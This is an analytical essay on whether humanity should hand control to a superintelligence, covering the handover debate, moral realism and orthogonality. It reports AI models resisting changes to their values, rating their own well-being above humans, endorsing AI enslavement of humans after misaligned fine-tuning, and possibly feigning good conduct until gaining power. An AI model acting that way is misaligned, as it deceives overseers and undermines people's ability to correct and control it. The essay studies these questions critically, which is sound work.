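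The dispute arose from Alexander's contrast between two visions of what to do about AI. In the first, which he credited to Plan A, scientists get the time and resources to solve alignment, and humanity enters the future with confidence. In the second, humanity outlaws any AI smarter than people "forever", which he thought would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The next day, Will Solfiac wrote on X, in a post that Torres reproduces, that it was "quite shocking" how many AI safety people would prefer "human disempowerment (via AI utopia)" to simply continuing human progress.

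"An early grave" is a forecast, presumably that something else will kill us if we never get a superintelligence to help. "Permanent civilizational childhood" is a value judgement. It implies that people who banned superintelligence and then spent the next million years curing diseases, writing symphonies and settling nearby planets by their own efforts would never have grown up. Solfiac would probably disagree with Alexander and say that doing these things for ourselves is what being grown up means.

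Solfiac still read a lot into one sentence. A person can oppose a permanent ban because they hope humans will control superintelligence, or will become far more intelligent themselves. Plan A also forbids superintelligence for about a decade, so Alexander was objecting to a ban that lasts "forever". Torres went further and took Alexander to be a "pro-extinctionist", but in that sentence Alexander names an early grave as one of the things he wants to avoid.

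Alexander soon gave a much clearer answer in the essay "Against Against Handover". *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the first of three newsletters on handoverism, lists the five versions of handover Alexander considered: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". They seem to differ a good deal in how much they leave to people. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects its citizens from violence, theft and fraud, so an AI night watchman would not interfere in most of life.

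Under the heading "God", Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and are convinced it is fully aligned. He would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Because he stipulates that the AI is safe, a prediction of disaster can't be the reason for refusing. Anyone who still refuses either disagrees with him about values or doubts that anybody could ever be in the position he describes.

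### The engineer who would have preferred something else

The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo brought the idea to a much larger audience on 11 November with *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). It begins with a man at one of the big AI laboratories who told her that humanity would end up under the rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could now prevent that. He most feared that everyone would die.

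Teslo mentions the successionists, including Elon Musk for his October post about the biological boot loader, but says she can say little to them. Her essay is for people who want humanity to survive. She warns them that even the futures their allies call good would make them comfortable dependants in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She can't see what democracy would mean there, at what point most of humanity would have agreed to such a future, or how people without work would remain useful to one another.

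The engineer at the laboratory and Alexander both accept handover, but for different reasons. The engineer accepts it because he expects it to happen. He says he would have preferred another outcome, so he would presumably choose to keep humans in control if researchers found a reliable way to do it. In Alexander's "God" case, everything has gone well and people still have the choice, but he would give up control anyway. A count of supporters, such as Teslo's estimate of 30–40% of the AI safety community, could include people who hold either view.

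### The case for handover

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans who command superintelligence would be dangerous. They might fight wars with it, or one group might use it to rule everyone else forever.
2. Humans probably can't stay in control of AIs much more intelligent than themselves for long.
3. People can build a benevolent AI and can tell that they have succeeded.
4. Such an AI would govern better than humans do.
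5. If an AI would govern better, humans should let it.

The first three are forecasts, and so is the fourth once people agree on what good government is for, such as peace and health. The fifth is a value judgement, which evidence about AI cannot establish.

The danger of human rule is real. Governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century. People sometimes escaped a tyranny only because its soldiers refused to shoot, and an army of obedient machines wouldn't refuse. But this danger is a reason not to let a few people command superintelligence, and spreading control among many people would also address it. Plan A tries to do that for a decade before anyone hands control to AI.

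Some people argue that human control can't last even though they dislike that conclusion. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks each proposed alternative is either worse than handover or too unstable to survive. The one exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He also quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that for decades the organisations that succeeded have been those that gave more of themselves to machines. Competition could end human control in this way without anyone deciding to end it. For example, if one bank lets its AI approve loans in a second and its rival waits a day for a human signature, the rival will lose customers until it stops requiring the signature.

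The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks humans can and should stay in control. According to Mowshowitz, Barak would use trustworthy AIs to monitor untrustworthy ones, and keep the trustworthy ones far enough ahead that the others never become able to endanger the world. This would work only if the speed of AI progress were limited, and Barak doesn't know a good way to limit it. Whether Barak or roon is right depends on engineering and economics.

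If roon is right, a supporter of handover doesn't need the fifth step. Someone who values self-government could still choose to give control to a good AI now to keep a worse one from taking it later. But the case for handover then depends heavily on the third step, and Teslo asks how anyone could tell that an AI was benevolent. An AI that only wanted power would have strong reason to behave well until it got it, so years of good conduct under human supervision would be weaker evidence of benevolence than they seem.

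### The case against

On 25 November Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and that executives elsewhere were pushing back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a long post on X. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...".

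凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) carries more of the post in Chinese translation. In the post, Amodei argues that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. That is partly true. One complaint about autocrats is that they govern badly, because nobody dares to tell them the truth and nobody can remove them when they go mad. This is a prediction, and a superintelligence that really was wise and kind would be an exception to it. The other complaint is that people are entitled to govern themselves even if someone else would do it better, and this applies to the best AI imaginable.

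The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains what would be wrong with control by even the best AI imaginable. A slave whose kind master never interferes can do as he likes, but he isn't free, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Alexander could reply that a benevolent AI would see how much people value running their own affairs and would leave most decisions to them. It might, and their lives would then feel much as they do now, but on Pettit's view they would still be living that way only with the AI's permission. Readers who think this makes no difference as long as the AI never withdraws its permission are probably closer to Alexander's position than they realise.

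Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes another loss, which has more to do with effort than with politics. Zhou's friend asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never tried to finish quickly, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou felt the same way about this as about the prospect of a godlike AI arranging the universe. This loss doesn't depend on who governs, because a superintelligence under perfect democratic control would still hold every record. If this is what bothers people, keeping control of AI will help only if they use that control to stop AI from doing some things.

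Another objection is about consent. Torres says that about 8.3 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over. That figure is rhetorical and doesn't come from a survey, but Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, also calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. Torres doubts that people would change their minds if they understood it better, and asks how the transition could happen peacefully if they didn't. A defender could propose a worldwide vote. But if 60% voted for handover, the other 40% couldn't try again in a few years, as they could after an ordinary election. Their grandchildren, who had no vote, couldn't reverse the decision either.

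Irreversibility also matters to people who care only about results. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that an apparently benevolent AI is a fraud, and that ten more years of study would cut this to 2%. If human rule carries a 1% chance of catastrophe over those ten years, waiting has a total risk of about 3% and is safer than handing over control now. But if humans with superintelligent tools have a 4% chance of destroying themselves in that time, waiting has a total risk of about 6%, and the cautious choice is to hand over now. Two people who disagree about this may just have different estimates of the risks, whereas someone who objects to being ruled at all would give the same answer whichever estimates were right.

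### Whether Amodei means it

Amodei's denial didn't convince Connor Williams, who argued on 5 December that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays and from what he calls much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But a day earlier, Mowshowitz had found that the denial matched all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of.

Critics also point to an old Anthropic slide. Lovely (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the slide came out during litigation and described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval or that the words were Amodei's. The phrase is also confusing, because people keep an AI in a box to stop it from controlling them, and an AI that ruled the world would be in control. The slide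 is a reason to ask Anthropic what it meant, but it is poor evidence of what Amodei wants.

His colleagues' statements can't establish his view either, and they don't all agree. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at Anthropic, rejected the claim by OpenAI's Dean Ball that there is a "silent consensus" for handing control to AI.

Connor Williams may have a stronger case if his point is about where Amodei's plans lead. Amodei could sincerely oppose rule by AI while running a company whose work makes it more likely. Lovely makes a similar complaint, that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people and nobody would. If Lovely is right, Amodei is inconsistent or mistaken about the consequences of his work, but he doesn't secretly support handing control to AI.

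Amodei argues in his defence that governing is different from doing a job. He is happy for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program, but he thinks society may need to limit using AI to build its successors. According to 凤凰网, he repeated Anthropic's position that it wouldn't be safe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight and understanding.

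The distinction is clear for cars and parliaments but less clear for cases in between. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI to write the national budget, and the members of parliament vote for it although none of them can follow the reasoning. They could still reject the budget, but they would have no basis for doing so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Humans could lose control this way without any country changing its constitution.

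### What Altman and Brockman said they would give up

OpenAI's leaders took a stronger position in public. At a conference in November, with Greg Brockman beside him, Sam Altman called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to Castro. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that both men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

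This value judgement is unusually useful because it ranks two outcomes that both have serious drawbacks. Most people in the industry say they want both superintelligence and human control. Altman and Brockman say which they would give up if they couldn't have both. Alexander's letter suggests the opposite preference, since he regards never building superintelligence as childhood or death, although he was writing about a permanent ban, not their exact choice. All three think human extinction would be terrible, and an interviewer who asked each of them only for a p(doom) would learn none of this.

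It is harder to know how much the statement would bind them. OpenAI is still building more capable models, and its leaders can say that the moment to choose hasn't come. The press was also accusing their main competitor of wanting to give away human control, which gave them a commercial reason to sound protective of it. Five days before their statement, Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they talked about human control but sold much the same products as everyone else. He has a commercial interest too. Better evidence of their commitment would be a decision that put OpenAI at a disadvantage, such as stopping work on a model it couldn't control while a rival carried on with its own.

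### Torres on what "successionism" leaves out

A person can insist on human control and still hope that humans will become something other than human. Torres points out that Altman doesn't appear to be a successionist, yet has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman has also signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon.

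Torres thinks the word "successionism" is misleading because many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism, including leading advocates of AI safety, still want posthumans to supersede our species. Torres prefers the label "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements. Torres describes a programme of first creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it, and doubts that anyone could do the first without the second.

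The obvious reply is that choosing to change isn't the same as being replaced by AIs, because people who are replaced are gone and somebody else has the future. A woman might take a treatment that lets her live for 300 years, later improve her memory with an implant, and by the end have little in common with *Homo sapiens*. She would have agreed to each change and would still be there to enjoy the result. If everyone did as she did, our species would be gone, but nobody would have died to make room for anybody else.

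This reply is reasonable, but it depends on people surviving the changes and choosing them freely. If a digital copy of a brain is only a copy, then uploading replaces the person much as an AI would, except that the replacement has the person's memories. The changes can also become hard to refuse. If employers hired only people with implants, parents might get implants for their children for the same reason they now teach them to read.

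Torres's evidence about particular people is uneven. Torres quotes Amodei as writing that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and notes that he also warned of risks. That speculation doesn't amount to saying that the biological species should end, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so publicly. Eliezer Yudkowsky wondered whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, which comes closer to a judgement about ordinary humans, but the remark is only part of a question. Torres also disagrees with other critics about Alexander. Solfiac read the letter to Pinker as support for disempowerment, and when Alexander imagines letting an AI choose a direction "for humanity", he assumes that humanity still exists.

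Torres is right that opposing AI successors is weak evidence that someone wants unmodified humans to exist in 300 years. A transhumanist could answer by promising that anyone who refuses enhancement will keep their land, their rights and their children. Posthumans would give up very little by keeping this promise. But people who relied on it would be in the position Teslo fears under a benevolent AI, safe only as long as someone much more powerful wanted them to be.

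## The assumption that a superintelligence would discover the true morality

When Scott Alexander imagined letting a godlike AI arrange the world, he stipulated that people had already aligned it. Some people think nobody would have to, because a mind that intelligent would work out for itself what is right and then do it. This is the convergence premise, the assumption that sufficiently intelligent agents would discover the true morality and act on it. The argument that uses it goes like this:

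1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would discover which moral claims are true.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them, whatever goals its makers had given it.
4. So whatever a superintelligence does with the world is probably right, and if it replaces us, that is probably right too.

Someone who accepts this argument can sound unworried about AI without saying why. For example, an engineer might think there is an even chance that a superintelligence will end the human race, but not count that as doom, on the assumption that it would do so only for an excellent reason. If the engineer then puts p(doom) at 1%, most listeners will take this to mean that people will almost certainly survive. But the 1% covers only what might go wrong earlier, such as a nuclear war before anyone finishes building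 the superintelligence. News that an AI system had lied to its testers wouldn't raise the figure much, since the engineer would say that the system wasn't yet intelligent enough to discover the true morality.

### How Yudkowsky came to believe it, and why he stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky now warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but in his teens and early twenties he relied on the convergence premise and left an unusually full record of doing so. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message he sent to a mailing list at 17, announced a web page about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours take over and the future becomes impossible to predict. The page's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

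He explains how he reached this view in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 post on the site Read the Sequences. His parents used to tell him that experience mattered more than intelligence, usually when he thought they were doing something unwise. When someone later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question for the same kind of excuse. He reasoned that he had needed intelligence to construct his own ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about when to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that a creature needs some intelligence to understand ethics, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough to make a creature moral.

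Yudkowsky did consider the possibility that there was no true morality to find. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that a superintelligence would conclude that all goals are worthless and simply stop. He didn't worry about this because he thought it "cancels out" of any decision about what to do. Let p be the probability that life has an objective meaning, and let G be how much better it would be, in that case, to build a superintelligence than not to. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so it makes no difference whether anyone builds one. The expected advantage of building it is therefore:

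p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = p × G

This is positive for any nonzero p, as long as G is positive. Yudkowsky thought G was positive because humans had argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, and a superintelligence could find the answer. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls that when people objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he took them to be saying either that doing so was right or that nothing was right. He thought neither was a reason to hold back.

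Yudkowsky noticed that human survival doesn't appear in this calculation. He had once assumed that ethical superintelligences, which he called Powers, would upgrade him into one of them. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He also said that these probabilities could be anywhere from 0% to 90% without much affecting his dedication to the Singularity, so his policy didn't depend on expecting people to live. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

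Nick Bostrom had already objected to this assumption in an email exchange with Yudkowsky in December 1998, pointing out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He was willing to grant that a superintelligence would recognise good and bad, but thought it was a separate question whether it would be motivated to act on this. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be every bit "as immoral as torturing little children to death".

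He also objected on practical grounds that nobody could foresee what an AI would do with a fixed rule about human survival. Given a careless definition of "human", it might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. This worry was sensible and he still holds it, but at the time he took it as a reason to leave morality to the AI. He admitted that if superintelligences weren't bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", and said he saw no way to find out except by trying.

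According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could have answered that if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect their preferences either. But these people would still have a motive to oppose his project, and one of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding it. Yudkowsky didn't want to take money from someone who might regret giving it.

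This doubt adds a possible loss to the calculation. If life has no objective meaning and the superintelligence kills everyone, people lose something they care about, a loss of size L. The expected advantage of building the superintelligence is now p × G − (1 − p) × L. If G and L are equal, building it makes sense only if p is above one half, so a small chance that life has an objective meaning is no longer enough.

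Yudkowsky started to think about how to write a backup morality into an AI. This led to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which describes how to design a benevolent AI. By his own account, he still saw this as a contingency plan, and even in 2002 he wasn't sure that his original plan would have failed.

In the 2008 posts, he identified a deeper mistake. He had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it, so he had assumed that either there was a true morality and the superintelligence would obey it, or there was none. He had overlooked the possibility that a true morality exists and the superintelligence understands it perfectly but doesn't care. In that case, building the superintelligence could be a catastrophe by the standards of the true morality.

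Yudkowsky says he doesn't trust his memory of his own mistakes, but his surviving messages from 1998 confirm the main points. At the time, he thought AI might well kill everyone, was quite calm about it, and could say exactly why.

### Would a superintelligence find moral truths?

A superintelligence can discover moral truths only if there are some. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that evolution makes moral realism hard to believe. She defines realism about value as the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, do not depend on any of our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection.

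Almost everyone thinks we have stronger obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay people who treat us well. Creatures who believed the opposite would neglect their young and attack their friends, so they would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value, though she stresses that the details are speculative.

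Realists then have to say how this influence is related to the moral truths, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our judgements in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of our judgements are probably wrong. If there is a relation, it must be that natural selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. But this is a poor scientific explanation, because parents who cared for their children would have left more descendants whether or not it was true that they ought to care. Street prefers antirealism, on which truths about value depend on our attitudes. Things can still matter on this view, since an antirealist can hold that what you have reason to do is whatever you would endorse after enough reflection.

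Natural selection didn't shape AI in this way, so a realist might hope that a superintelligence would see moral truths more clearly than we do. But if it learns morality from human writing, it starts from the same judgements that Street says evolution has distorted. Without that starting point, it would need some way to perceive moral truths directly, and nobody knows what that would be. We would also have trouble checking its conclusions. If it announced that humans ought to be replaced by something better, we would struggle to tell whether our horror was a sign that it was wrong or merely a product of evolution.

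Realists have replied to Street. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, draw on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's answer to a similar challenge. Darwin had suggested that if people lived like bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on common-sense moral rules, but not on the abstract principle that everyone's good counts equally. Evolution wouldn't have favoured that principle, since a parent who cared equally about everyone's children would probably have raised fewer of their own.

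De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we grasp this principle by reason, much as we grasp mathematics. Natural selection favoured reasoning because it is useful, and once our ancestors could reason, they could also discover truths that did not help them survive. As Crisp (2025) explains, they argue that if the utilitarian principle is true and we can know it by thought alone, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal.

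This is the best support in the philosophical literature for the idea that a superintelligence would discover the true morality. But the same reasoning also makes it likelier that the true morality would favour replacing humans, so it isn't reassuring for anyone who wants humanity to survive. If the true morality is impartial and aims at the greatest total well-being, it gives no special weight to humans and would favour replacing them whenever the same resources could support much happier machines.

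Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, doubts the reply. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence that people converge on universal benevolence. Crisp answers that these traditions mostly base benevolence on roles and reciprocity, which is very different from impersonal utilitarianism. He also points out that evolution wouldn't favour pure egoism any more than pure impartiality, since it favours some concern for oneself and one's family. So if a principle gains credibility because evolution wouldn't have produced it, egoism gains as much as benevolence does, and the argument gives no more reason to expect a benevolent superintelligence than a perfectly egoistic one.

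Evolution also easily explains the belief that suffering is bad, because animals that didn't mind pain would soon have injured themselves. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that we owe more to our own children, it should discredit the belief about suffering too, and utilitarianism depends on it. Utilitarians could reply that the badness of suffering is obvious on reflection, but most parents would say the same about their duties to their children.

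Crisp does think that no reasonable person could deny a modest version of the utilitarian principle, which is that if two actions are otherwise alike, there is a reason to choose the one that produces more happiness. A superintelligence might well discover that. But replacing humanity differs from leaving it alone in more than the happiness produced, because it could involve killing people, breaking promises or ignoring what almost everyone wants. The modest principle provides no way to weigh these against happiness, and philosophers have never agreed on one.

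The young Yudkowsky took their disagreement as a sign that the problem is too difficult for human brains, in which case a more powerful mind might solve it. It could equally be a sign that there is no true morality to find, or that the answer depends on who is asking.

### Would it act on what it found?

David Hume thought that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but that reason alone can't make us want anything. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In "The Singularity" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that this dispute might have enormous practical importance. If Kant was right, and more intelligent minds are also more rational, then an explosion of machine intelligence would bring an explosion of morality.

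Chalmers leans toward Hume and points out several gaps in the Kantian argument. A mind might be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense. Kant may also have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which wouldn't come automatically with skill at science or engineering. Even if Kant is right, that has a disadvantage for us, because a superintelligence that judged some values irrational might reject the values we gave it.

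A related dispute is whether moral belief motivates by itself. Suppose a depressed woman believes she ought to visit her sick father but feels no inclination to go. Externalists say she has a moral belief without a motive, and that most of us act on our moral beliefs only because we also want to do what is right. Internalists think a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation. They say either that she does have some motivation to go but her depression outweighs it, or that she no longer really believes she ought to go.

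Internalism supports the convergence premise less than it seems to. Most internalists claim only that moral belief brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. And if a mind must be motivated by a moral belief to have it, then a superintelligence that could recite every moral truth without being motivated by any of them wouldn't have moral beliefs. It could still predict what people would do and make plans to stop them. So internalism only replaces the doubt about whether a superintelligence would act on moral truths with doubt about whether it would fully grasp them.

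In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, the view that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

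Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A superintelligence might have moral beliefs that motivate it, along with other desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its mind might work so differently from ours that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

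Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational, and many people would agree. But the man could still be intelligent. He could find the best surgeon in the country, negotiate a good price and book a painful operation for next Tuesday, and his plan would probably work.

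The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom doesn't claim that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely, or that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we chose. A defender of convergence could therefore accept that a sand-counting superintelligence is possible and still expect the AIs people build to be moral. But intelligence alone can't guarantee this, so the forecast needs evidence about the particular methods used to build those AIs.

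Bostrom thinks an AI with bad goals would usually have a reason to keep them even after discovering better ones, although some people hope it would switch. If its goals changed, its future self would stop pursuing the goals it has now. Similarly, most parents would refuse a pill that made them happier but stopped them loving their children. An exception he mentions is an agent that already wants to be motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Designers could try to build an AI like that, one that wanted to find out what is right and do it. But they would be giving it that motive, whereas the convergence premise implies that it would acquire the motive without their help.

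An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) adds that superintelligence might develop from programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, playing chess or comforting lonely people, and that it is ridiculous to expect them all to have the same goals. Even if Kant was right about beings with conscious goals and values, a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without having any.

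In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky makes the most general case against his former view. He says no argument could convince every possible mind, because a mind is a physical system, and for any mind that accepts an argument, engineers could in principle build a nearly identical one that rejects it. A trillion bits could describe up to two to the power of a trillion different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

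A Kantian can reply that some of these minds would be broken, just as a calculator that adds 2 and 2 and prints 5 is broken and doesn't refute arithmetic. This is a fair reply, and it saves the idea that moral truths are binding on every rational being. But if an AI got arithmetic wrong, its bridges would fall down and its makers would soon notice and fix it, whereas an AI that was indifferent to morality might design excellent bridges. Commercial pressure removes errors that make a system worse at its work, and indifference to morality may not be one of them, at least while the system has reason to behave well.

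In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) assumes that a sentient superintelligence would have moral beliefs and act on them, but doesn't assume that greater intelligence makes a mind more moral. Van Belle lists eight principles that a superintelligence might follow. He has low confidence that more sentient beings would be more moral, but high confidence that a superintelligence would give fewer rights and resources to species it considered less sentient. The paper describes these ratings as personal impressions. If they are right, even a superintelligence that sincerely followed its moral beliefs might rank humans roughly where we rank sheep.

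### Why realism doesn't settle whether replacement would be good

A moral realist can still be terrified of AI. They might believe that killing eight billion people is objectively wrong and expect a superintelligence to do it anyway, because its goals don't include acting morally. Realism makes the prospect worse in one way, since the killing would remain objectively wrong whatever the machines' values were.

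Even if a superintelligence discovered the true morality and acted on it, we couldn't tell whether humans would survive. It might turn out that every person has a right to go on living, which would make us safer than we have ever been, or that only the total amount of well-being matters. Chalmers noted that if an AI valued human beings only as it valued any conscious or intelligent life, our chances of survival would be unclear at best. The convergence argument therefore supports replacement only if replacement is right, and anyone defending replacement still has to explain why it would be. If moral realism is true, Sigal Samuel's question "more valuable to whom?" has an answer, but we don't know it.

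People who reject moral realism can also welcome replacement. If Street is right that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, then someone who thinks carefully for years and still prefers a galaxy of brilliant conscious machines to one full of people hasn't overlooked anything. Others will probably oppose them, but can't prove them wrong by showing there are no moral truths. Richard Sutton comes close to this position when he says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring.

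People can agree about realism and still disagree about replacement. Two realists may disagree about whether the true morality favours humans, and two antirealists may want different things. Realism matters in practice mainly when someone also accepts the convergence premise, because only then does realism give them a reason to stop worrying about what the AI will value.

### What language models show

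Researchers have started to measure what AI systems prefer. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues put together descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, showed language models two at a time and asked which they preferred. From the answers they estimated how highly each model valued every outcome. They treated the value of an outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of a model preferring outcome x to outcome y is:

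P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks x half the time. If the average for x is higher by twice the combined spread, it picks x about 98% of the time.

More capable models were more consistent. In the largest ones, the chance of a circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' sets of values are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge had values more like each other's, with a smaller spread between them.

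Shared training data would produce this pattern even if there were no moral truths, so the pattern doesn't show that models are beginning to converge on them. Companies train their models on much the same books and websites. Larger models learn the attitudes in that material more accurately, so they end up closer to it and therefore to one another. Similarly, good students who use the same textbook give more similar answers than poor students do, even where the textbook is wrong. Companies then use similar training methods to make their models helpful and polite, which should make them even more alike.

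The values themselves don't look much like moral truths that the models discovered. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Neither Kant nor Singer would consider these values moral progress. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to protect their goals, whatever those goals are.

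Some of these results may come from the method. A model with no preference between two lives still has to name one if the question doesn't allow a tie. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025) that small changes in how researchers ask survey questions of this kind, including whether they offer a neutral option, can change the answers a lot. If so, the strange exchange rates between nationalities are weak evidence of what a model values. But the same doubt applies to the convergence, which comes from the same sort of question.

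Convergence among models would count as evidence of moral truth only if they reached the same conclusions from different starting points. Researchers could train one model only on texts from ancient slave societies and another only on modern texts. If both came to condemn slavery as they grew more capable, even though the first had read almost no arguments against it, shared data would be a poor explanation for their agreement. A moral realist could welcome this result, but a sceptic would want to know whether the first model also stopped helping slave owners when they asked.

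Other experiments suggest that a capable model's values can change without any loss of intelligence. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In about a fifth of its answers, it gave malicious advice or made other harmful statements, such as that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples had the same flawed code but the user requested it for a computer security class, so the apparent dishonesty seems to have mattered more than the code.

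The model retained its knowledge of what people consider right and wrong, including the moral philosophy in its training data, but a few thousand examples were enough to make it act against most of that philosophy. A defender of convergence can say that GPT-4o is far from superintelligent and that a wiser mind would resist such training. That may be true, and no experiment on today's models can rule it out. But so far, a model's values seem to depend heavily on how people train it, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

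### Who relies on the premise

Apart from the young Yudkowsky, few people who accept displacement or replacement depend on the whole convergence premise. Sutton doubts that there are universal values for a superintelligence to find, and his pride in succession has other sources. Derek Shiller expects engineers to design artificial creatures with good characters, and he argues for his moral principle himself rather than leaving it to the machines. Robin Hanson relies on descent and shared laws, neither of which requires AIs to be wiser than we are about ethics. Guillaume Verdon, like the young Yudkowsky, trusts something much larger than humanity to produce good results, but he trusts a process of growth and selection that doesn't require anyone to discover the true morality.

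Lumpenspace claims that a new intelligence won't have boring goals. This assumes that intelligences converge on being interesting rather than on being good, and the orthogonality thesis is just as much of a problem for it. Elon Musk's hope that a curious AI would find humans worth preserving is less vulnerable to this objection, because he wants people to build the curiosity in.

Daniel Faggella comes closer to accepting the convergence premise. He hopes for higher goods that humans can't imagine, and his written definition of a worthy successor suggests that moral value follows from greater capability. But he fears an unworthy successor, which he would have no reason to do if he fully accepted the premise. In her idea of "cosmic alignment," Ginevra Davis also assumes that there are deeper values to find. She would build AI to look for them, so she doesn't need to assume that every superintelligence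 would.

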